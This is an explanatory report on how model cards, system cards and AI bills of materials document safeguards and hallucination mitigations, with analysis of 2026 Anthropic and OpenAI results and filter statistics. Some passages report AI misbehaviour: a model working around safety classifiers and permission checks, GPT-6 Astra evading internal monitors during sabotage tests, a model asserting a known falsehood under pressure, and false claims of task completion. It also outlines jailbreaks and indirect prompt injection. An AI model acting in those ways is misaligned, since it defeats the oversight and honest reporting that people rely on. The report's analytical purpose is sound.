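# How Model Cards, AI Bills of Materials and System Documentation Record Safeguards and Hallucination Mitigations

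## What are model records, and what should they say about safeguards and hallucination?

A model record is a document or data file that describes a generative AI model or a product or service built on one. Generative AI models learn from large collections of data to produce text, images, code or other output. The companies that make them (developers) usually publish a record with each release, covering the model's uses, test results and limits. Companies that build the models into products or services (deployers) may keep their own records. Some records fill a page or two, others more than two hundred, and some exist only as structured data for software to read.

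Buyers, regulators and researchers consult these records partly to learn what a company has done about harm from the model and about hallucination. Developers and deployers try to prevent or limit harm with safeguards. Hallucination, which the US standards agency NIST calls confabulation, is output stated as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support. The information on both subjects varies a good deal between records because the industry has no single template, as Google notes in its guidance for developers.

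### Four kinds of record

The model card, the oldest of these formats, describes one model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it as a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They intended it for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by its decisions. Their main concern was that a model might work well on average but badly for some groups. Their two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments, do not generate text, so the original format had no dedicated place for hallucination. It had one prompt about safeguards, under ethical considerations: "What risk mitigation strategies were used during model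 development?" The current outline in Google's *Explore a model card* includes data filtering in the model summary and mitigations next to the safety test results.

System cards came later. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the ranking of Instagram's feed. It explained that model cards had not been enough because products often combine several models with ordinary software, and the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and help recommend posts in another. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the idea, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data the system uses. Meta hoped that both experts and ordinary users would understand the resulting cards.

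The term "system card" has since been used more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a long release report covering training data, the company's internal use of the models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) describes an earlier case, OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5. That card described a product that routed each request to one of several models, but its main tests covered only particular models within that product. The title "system card" is therefore a poor guide to what a document covers, and readers have to look for the passage that defines the system.

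An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. It developed from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that security teams use to find every product containing a newly discovered flaw. Build tools can generate much of an AIBOM automatically, and its usual readers are security and purchasing staff and their software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, links such inventories to the system card to show which models and versions a system uses. How much an AIBOM can record about safeguards depends on the fields in its format.

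The last kind of record is the technical file, which a company prepares so that regulators can judge whether a system meets the law. The public may never see it. The best-known template is Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, the Act's documentation and disclosure requirements for high-risk systems cover data sources, architecture and general logic, testing procedures, and performance and its limits.

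In most cases, the company that wrote the record also made or sells the model or system it describes. When they proposed model cards, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

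### A model and the system built on it

A model, in the strict sense, is a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the design that uses them. A system is everything that a user encounters, including the instructions, document search, filters, tools and monitoring around the model.

A hypothetical insurer offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about their policies. The insurer downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for others to run, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past exchanges between customers and staff. It adds a retrieval step, which searches the insurer's policy documents and gives the model relevant passages. An output filter blocks any answer that reveals another customer's details or promises payment of a claim. Finally, a citation checker, which is a second model, compares each statement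 in an answer with the policy clause cited for it.

The model card that came with the download describes the weights before the insurer fine-tuned them. The developer did not know about the insurer's retrieval step, filter or checker, so only the insurer can document those. A developer may also run a filter on its own servers and describe it in a release report, but a deployer who downloads the weights does not receive that filter. Refusals that the developer trained into the model do come with the weights, although fine-tuning can weaken them. A record therefore has to show whether each safeguard is in the model or in the system around it.

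The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement two months later, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A record of the weights alone would not distinguish the two products.

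Even when one document covers both products, its descriptions can be inconsistent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the card's summary as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on evaluation methods as a model with "no safeguards". The second phrase may refer only to the test set-up. The card identifies which product each test used, but readers have to reconcile the two phrases to know what safeguards were active during a Mythos test.

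Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the risk of a retrieval assistant often depends less on the base model than on who is allowed to read which documents in the store, how far the assistant's data connections reach and what it keeps in temporary memory. If the insurer's assistant retrieves someone else's policy, the fault is in the document store's permissions, which no model card covers.

### Where safeguards act

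Developers and deployers can intervene at six layers. Data filtering removes material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, from the training data before training, so that the model is less likely to learn it. During training, developers adjust the model's weights using examples and ratings of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. System instructions (the system prompt) are text that a deployer places before each conversation. The deployer can rewrite them in minutes, but the model does not always follow them.

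Input and output filters check the user's request or the model's draft answer and can block either. Many are classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. These filters are guardrails, meaning safeguards outside the model's weights that check or block inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. Access limits restrict who may use a model or a particular function. Monitoring checks actual use for misuse and faults, often afterwards, so that staff can close an account or repair a filter.

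Anthropic's September card mentions all six, some in much more detail than others. The introduction lists deduplication and classification among the data-cleaning methods but does not describe what the classification removed. Training aimed to instil the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's chat site improved the handling of harmful requests. The cybersecurity classifiers also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it works on their accuracy. Access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting. Monitoring of internal use found that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

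Data filtering and training shape the weights, so the model card is the natural place to record them. The other four layers are specific to each deployment, and different companies may deploy the same model.

### Hallucination and the methods against it

The definition of hallucination covers two different faults. An answer can be false, as when the insurer's assistant gives the wrong legal deadline for a complaint to the ombudsman. It can also lack support in the supplied source, as when the policy allows 30 days to report a theft and the assistant answers 60. Either fault can occur without the other. An assistant that repeats an out-of-date policy document gives a supported but wrong answer, while one that adds a correct fact from its training goes beyond its source. A test for one fault can therefore miss the other, and the main mitigations do not all address the same one.

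*Training to abstain.* A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know. Developers encourage this by changing what training rewards. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which beats abstaining only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess with a chance of success scores better on average than abstaining. With a penalty of three points, answering scores better only when *p* is above 75%. The penalty also makes the model withhold some answers it would have got right. Conversely, in Anthropic's results on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

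A retrieval system splits documents into passages and usually converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. Retrieval is the usual way to ground an answer, which means tying it to supplied or retrieved documents. It fails when the search returns the wrong passage or when the model departs from the right one.

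*Citation* means that the model attaches to each statement a pointer to its source passage. This mostly makes hallucinations easier to notice, and only if someone checks the citations. A simple program can confirm that the cited passage exists, but checking whether it supports the statement is harder. Google similarly advises giving users a way to validate answers to factual questions.

A second model checks the draft answer by breaking it into separate statements and comparing each with the retrieved passages. The system can then delete unsupported statements, generate a new draft or transfer the customer to a person. The checker lets some unsupported statements through and blocks some supported ones. It also can't detect errors in the documents, since it has nothing else to compare the answer with.

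### What a useful entry states

Many records cover safeguards and hallucination in a single sentence, such as "the model may produce inaccurate output". That is true of every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two models or decide where a person needs to check the answers. A useful entry on a safeguard or hallucination mitigation states what the measure is, where it acts, which version it applies to, what it should stop, how it was tested, the result, and what still gets through.

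It is easy to overlook which version of a model or its safeguards a record describes. Mitchell and colleagues showed why this matters with their toxicity classifier, whose first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and whose fifth did much better. Safeguards can change even faster, without a new model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A record written at launch would by then have described much stricter safeguards than those in use. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards it deployed with Fable 5. A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether Anthropic meant the launch settings or the looser ones.

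Test results need the most supporting detail. The AI Research Center points out that a statement that a model "achieved 82 percent accuracy" leaves out details including the dataset version, prompts, scoring method, system configuration, uncertainty and date. For instance, a grounding score for the insurer's assistant measured with the citation checker switched off would reveal little about the service customers use.

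Sidhpurwala and colleagues give a worked example of an entry for an imaginary health chatbot. Users have found that they can draw dangerous medical advice from the chatbot by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The team gives the hazard an identifier, makes a separate safety-checking model more sensitive to such questions, adds a line to the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card. The new entry records the measure, its place in the system, the version and the hazard. It omits the test method, the result and any remaining failures, although the fictional team did test the fix, so readers can't tell how much stronger the guardrail is. The proposed format has a place for evaluation results, but the example leaves them out of the change log.

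For the insurer's citation checker, the two styles of entry compare as follows. All the figures are invented.

| | Vague entry: "The assistant may produce inaccurate output" | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Not stated | A second model compares each statement with the policy clause cited for it |
| Where it acts | Not stated | After the draft answer, before the customer sees it; outside the main model's weights |
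| Version | Not stated | Assistant 1.4, checker 2.1, policy documents as of 2 November 2026 |
| What it should stop | "Inaccurate output" | Statements about cover, limits or deadlines that the cited clause does not support |
| Test | Not stated | 400 past customer questions in English, run with the checker off and on; two claims handlers judged every answer |
| Result | Not stated | Answers with an unsupported statement fell from 46 to 11 of 400 (2.8%; 95% interval about 1.5% to 4.9%); the checker also withheld 14 of 354 sound answers |
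| What still gets through | Unspecified | Errors in the policy documents themselves; exceptions that depend on two clauses together; other languages, which nobody tested |

With the full entry, the insurer's staff could decide to send questions about combined exclusions to a person and to repeat the test whenever the policy documents change.

Publishing this much carries a risk, because a list of what gets past a safeguard can help an attacker. Meta raised this problem when it introduced system cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing the design, the evaluation methods and the broad hazards, and sharing filter thresholds and working bypasses only with trusted parties. The AI Research Center adds that a public record can still state what kind of information is withheld, why, and who may review it, so that readers don't assume a confidential test never took place. The insurer could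 publish the test and failure rate for its output filter but withhold the wording of the questions that get past it.

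## What do developers' cards report about safeguards?

The 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI list many safeguards and give test results for some of them. The results are hard to compare because the two companies test different layers against different requests, and sometimes turn the filters off before testing. Readers who want to know how often dangerous requests get through have to work out the denominator of each percentage.

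### Which safeguards the cards name

OpenAI describes a layered approach in which it trains the model to refuse some requests, runs classifiers around the model, and later detects and disrupts misuse. For GPT-5.6, the company strengthened the classifiers and added some that check the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, it put more work into the refusals.

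OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some of these protections depend on the user. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic role-play for users the company believes are under 18. Around the model, OpenAI added measures that hide some sensitive content, suggest breaks and give parents controls. A monitor also covers all external use in which the model operates tools, and looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions that originate with the model. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, but the card's opening overview gives no rate.

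Anthropic's Fable differs from Mythos in having certain biology and cybersecurity classifiers. When one of them detects a risky request, the system often has a less capable model answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

Both companies also document safeguards outside their cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of its models, including the classifiers that block actions and the monitoring's limitations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, describes safeguards throughout a model's life, from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research to protections against misuse after release. Someone who reads only the cards may therefore miss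 some safeguards.

### Results with the safeguards on and off

OpenAI ran its main refusal tests for GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. It did the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. OpenAI says users also face classifiers, which make a successful jailbreak much harder. But it ran the tests for under-18 users with the age protections in place. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The scores for teenagers and adults, which appear a page or two apart, therefore describe different set-ups.

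Results with and without the outer safeguards can differ greatly. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. One benchmark contains requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of these requests. Versions with full production safeguards refused 100%, because the classifiers blocked every one. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark without classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% with the classifiers off.

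If SecureBio had tested only the production versions, it would have recorded 100% before and after the fix and missed that one of the two layers had almost stopped working on these requests. SecureBio argues that the inner layer still matters because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and a developer may turn them off for trusted users.

Results with the safeguards off do not describe what the public can get from a model. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's test of practical virology knowledge, far above the median expert. SecureBio left refused questions out of that score and warns that the result doesn't measure the help available under production safeguards. But a downloaded open-weight model comes without the developer's filters, so only results with those filters off apply to it.

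Anthropic published benchmark scores side by side for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, and ran its standard safety tests on Mythos. The technology blogger paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would mean that false alarms caused the whole gap.

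According to paddo's account of the same card, all the successful attacks in Anthropic's own tests involved answers from the fallback model. A test of Fable's weights alone would have missed them. The fallback model is part of the system people use, so it needs its own entry in the record.

Developers may also test safety and capability at different model settings. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before answering, because most use happens there. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Readers therefore can't assume that the safety scores hold at the highest setting.

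### What the percentages measure

For the model itself, cards usually report the share of answers that break the developer's rules, or the share that do not. OpenAI calls the latter the safe completion rate. A safe completion can be a refusal or an answer that explains the general subject but leaves out the dangerous part.

A refusal rate is a cruder measure because some answers don't fit well under either "refused" or "complied". In some of the cases that SecureBio did not count as refusals, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and went on helping. SecureBio judged that this could reduce the direct risk, but that a user might still apply the advice to something harmful.

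A model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score, so developers also count refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI plots the two measures against each other for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark likewise includes hazardous and benign biology questions.

Scores depend on the choice of test questions as much as on the model. OpenAI builds its main benchmark from difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It adds that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change. Even the same model's score in a later card may differ from its launch score, since OpenAI may have tested a newer version.

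Jailbreak tests have a similar bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models are likely to score lower. If OpenAI built the cyber set the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI took half of the fixed set from an attacker not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers.

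### Recall and false alarms

A filter's recall is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, so it also depends on how common harmful requests are.

Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The filter catches 95 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms.

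| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms are false. A card that gave only the recall would mislead a buyer, who would probably take "95%" to mean that an alarm is usually right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The same filter's precision would be higher if more of the requests were harmful. If 10,000 of the million were, about 49% of its alarms would be right.

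The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the alarm triggers. A fallback gives a harmless user a somewhat weaker answer, but closing the account would be far more serious. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm in the example, they would need about 336 hours to find the 95 harmful requests.

Companies often publish figures that cover only part of a safeguard's performance. The US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before the models returned in July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure is the classifier's recall for a single technique and doesn't cover other techniques or the number of harmless requests it blocks.

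*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August change cut fallbacks by 85% in the company's own testing, but not how the change affected recall. In the invented example, an 85% cut in false alarms would take them from 9,999 to about 1,500. The drop in total alarms would be almost the same whether recall stayed at 95% or fell to 60%, because harmful requests cause only a small share of the alarms. Readers need the recall before and after the change to judge it.

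OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 card that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The new safeguards probably cover a wider range of activity, some of it innocent. If the traffic and the definition of harmful activity had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards could have caught at most about a tenth of that activity, which is less likely. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

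Counting fallbacks by session rather than by request can also change how common they seem. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If each harmless request had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a session of five requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵), and a session of fifty would have a 39% chance. So heavy users could meet fallbacks regularly while the average across all sessions stayed low.

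### Zero failures and repeated attacks

A safeguard that stops all 300 independent harmful requests in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.00994. Statisticians approximate this limit with the "rule of three", which puts it at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. Lowering it to 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

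The requests must also be independent of one another and resemble those the safeguard will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one question amount to far fewer than 300 tests. SecureBio's 100% refusal rates are strong evidence of a repair, because the earlier refusal rate was 2.1%, but the smallest failure rate they can rule out also depends on the number and variety of the requests.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material so that the model will follow them instead of the user. OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries. If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. At the earlier rate, it would be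 about 98%. This is a large improvement, but a company whose assistant reads thousands of untrusted emails a day should still expect some injections to work.

In another test, OpenAI measures how well the model withstands repeated attempts to get unsafe help. An automated attacker converses with the model, adjusts its approach after each answer and gets a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to what a real defender faces. Because the pass rate falls as the number of attempts rises, a reported rate means little without that number.

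Layering safeguards reduces the risk, but by an uncertain amount. Suppose a model fails on 8.5% of jailbreak requests and a classifier misses 5% of harmful ones. If the failures were independent, about 0.4% of the requests would get past both. In practice, a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely to get past the classifier too. In the worst case, the model would answer every request the classifier misses, and the combined rate would be 5%. Finding the true rate requires a test with both layers on.

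### Four safeguards compared

The table lists four results from Anthropic, OpenAI and SecureBio under the headings of a full entry, with an extra row for the state of the safeguards during the test.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | Fable 5, July classifier | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Trained refusals and biology classifiers | Trained refusals | A new classifier | Safeguards that can hand a request to a fallback model |
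| Where it acts | In the weights and around the model | In the weights | Around the model | Around the model |
| Version | Pre-release versions, October and November 2026 | September 2026 release | Fable 5 on its return in July 2026 | September 2026 release |
| What it should stop | Help with evading DNA-synthesis screening | Disallowed help with cyberattacks | One known jailbreak technique | Certain high-risk cybersecurity tasks |
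| Test | SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark | OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Attempts that use the technique | Terminal-Bench, with ordinary tasks |
| Safeguards on or off | Both | The figure describes the model's own refusals | On | Fable's safeguards against Mythos's looser ones |
| Result | Off: 2.1% refused, then 100% after an update. On: 100% | 91.5% refused; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Over 99% blocked | 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 |
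| What still gets through | Nothing in the final tests, within the limits of the sample | 8.5% of the test requests, before any classifier acts | Up to 1% of attempts with this technique; others lie outside the figure | Not measured by this benchmark |

SecureBio's result is the most useful of the four because it separates the layers and covers the versions before and after a repair. The first three results don't show how many harmless requests the same safeguard stops. The Terminal-Bench gap gives an idea of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary work, but not of how many attacks they prevent. A buyer choosing between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra could not use these figures to rank their safeguards.

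Developers' cards describe some safeguard changes in only one sentence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats a point from the safety overview in the GPT-6.2 card: OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Mowshowitz credited the company for reporting this plainly and considered the problem only partly mitigated. The sentence is valuable because it records a regression that a table of final scores could easily miss. A full entry would also give the rates before and after the adjustment, and the effect on harmless requests.

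### What developers withhold

Developers withhold some details of their safeguards for security reasons and others for commercial reasons. Anthropic redacts the public version of its *Risk Report* and devotes a section to the scope of the redactions. The sharpest recent dispute was over a safeguard that Anthropic disclosed in a card but planned not to tell users about when it was active.

Anthropic published the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes new measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and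 that without these limits the people most willing to break those terms would gain the most.

The cybersecurity and biology filters told users when they acted, as Interconnects noted, but this one would make the answers worse without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traced the outcry to a statement "tucked away on page 13". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile".

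Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that an earlier version of the card had described the safeguard's initial form. The revised safeguard sends the request to an Opus model, as the other filters do. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version, and a word that had described this safeguard as a different kind from the others.

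A serious argument for this kind of secrecy is that it denies attackers feedback. If they can see that an attempt was blocked, they can change the wording until one succeeds. Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A company that wants to stop rivals from training on its model's answers has little reason to explain how it recognises them.

However, a user who receives a deliberately weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, so they don't know to check it or use another tool. False alarms make this worse. The hypothetical filter above would give bad answers to 9,999 harmless users in every million requests, and they couldn't report an error they had no way to notice. Interconnects observed that examples of the visible filters at work were spreading online soon after launch and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Such complaints give a developer evidence for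 correcting a filter, but a hidden safeguard produces very few of them.

Secrecy may not last long either. In July, according to paddo, many users wrongly believed that Anthropic had made the Fable 5 model itself less capable. An outside benchmarking group took only a day to find that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Developers have the strongest case for withholding working attacks and detection rules, and a much weaker one for withholding recall, false-alarm rates and sample sizes. A determined attacker can estimate a filter's recall by trying it, but an ordinary buyer can't send thousands of dangerous requests without breaking the terms of service. A developer might fairly object that publishing a poor figure would invite attacks on a weakness it has not yet repaired, which justifies delaying publication. SecureBio, for example,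 gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November, and published the 2.1% figure on 2 December, after the repair and the model's release.

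## What do developers' cards report about hallucination, and what do the numbers mean?

Developers have less reason to withhold a hallucination rate than the details of a filter, because the rate helps attackers very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on hallucination but explain much less about what they did to reduce it. The usual measures of hallucination can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

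### Results in the cards

In September, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The test was closed-book, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in training, without web search or documents. A correct answer earned a point, an incorrect one lost a point and an abstention scored zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question, more than every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error.

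Models that behave very differently can get the same net score. A model that answered 57% of the questions correctly and abstained on the rest would score 0.57, and so would one that answered every question and got 21.5% wrong. Anthropic therefore also charts the shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

The card has a separate measure for input hallucination, in which a model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. Two investigator models put each Claude model through about 4,100 test scenarios, and Anthropic reports the average rate or severity on a scale that goes up to ten. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models and made fewer false claims to have completed a task. The scale mixes frequency with severity, so readers can't convert these scores into a percentage of answers.

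Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or a system prompt. When steered by the system prompt, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, although its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false. This is compatible with its better results on hallucination, because those tests measure mistakes rather than falsehoods that someone asked for, though both give the customer a false answer.

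Anthropic ran the closed-book test on Mythos, but most people use Fable, which sometimes passes a question to a fallback model. In September, Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, gave Fable 5.1 with the fallback on a net score of 43 on a scale from −100 to 100. Anthropic's result for Mythos would be 57 on the same scale. The fallback, the model settings, the grading and Anthropic's use of only the public questions could each explain part of the gap.

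Some model cards' summaries report only whether hallucination got better or worse. Anthropic wrote that hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That sentence doesn't give the size of the improvement or specify whether it concerns false facts, misread inputs or both.

OpenAI has measured hallucination in longer answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checks the claims in each answer. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of answers had at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, so the rates fell by 47% and 34%. GPT-5's rates were lower than GPT-5.1's, at 1.1% and 7.3%, so the reductions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 were 27% and 21%.

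Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions hallucination only once, as CCStartup noted, in a warning under "Known Limitations" that the model may share some general limitations of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). In a separate December 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a closed-book test of short factual questions, had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The remaining 27.9% could be wrong answers, abstentions or a mixture, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't give a hallucination rate.

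| Model | Test | How answers were judged | Result | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | AA-Omniscience, public questions, no search | Correct, incorrect or abstention | Net score 0.57 | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| Mythos 5.1 | Automated audit of misrepresented inputs | Average score for rate or severity | Charted on a scale up to ten | Significantly lower |
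| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | A model with web access checks claims | 0.8% of claims incorrect; 5.8% of answers with a major error | Down from 1.5% and 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (announcement) | SimpleQA Verified, no search | A model compares the answer with a reference answer | 72.1% correct | Up from 54.5% |

### What developers credit for the change

Anthropic links the Mythos 5.1 result to the model abstaining less often, but the card's section on factual hallucination doesn't identify the training change that reduced abstention.

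*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and reduced hallucination as "core training objectives" for the model. These are goals rather than mitigations, and Anthropic could have pursued them by penalising wrong answers, by training on examples of admitted ignorance or in some other way. Each method would have different side effects.

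OpenAI came closer to describing a mitigation in its August 2025 card for GPT-5. It said it had trained the models to browse the web effectively for up-to-date information, and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge. It also published error rates well below those of its earlier models. The card gives a rough idea of what OpenAI worked on, but not of how much that work contributed to the lower error rates.

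Comparing two releases can't show why one hallucinates less, because developers change many things at once. The newer model may know more, abstain more or search better. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 might have ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience because of its size and the computing power used to train it. If so, these factors would lower the number of wrong answers without any method aimed at hallucination.

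A developer can isolate the effect of a search tool by running the same model on the same questions with the tool on and off. The effect of a training measure is harder to isolate because nobody can switch it off afterwards, so the developer would have to train a second version without it. That is expensive for the largest models but practical for a smaller one. The result might not apply exactly to the larger models, but it would still be better evidence than a comparison between two releases.

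Cards that refer back to earlier cards add to the difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) directs readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the newer model's architecture and training dataset. Someone trying to explain any difference in hallucination between the two models would find the same description of training data for both.

### How the tests treat abstention

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 as a collection of short questions, each with a single correct answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that it had wrong reference answers, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics. Their replacement, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions and clearer instructions for the model that grades the answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, about half of the questions are about politics, science and technology, or art, and the most common kind of answer is a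 date.

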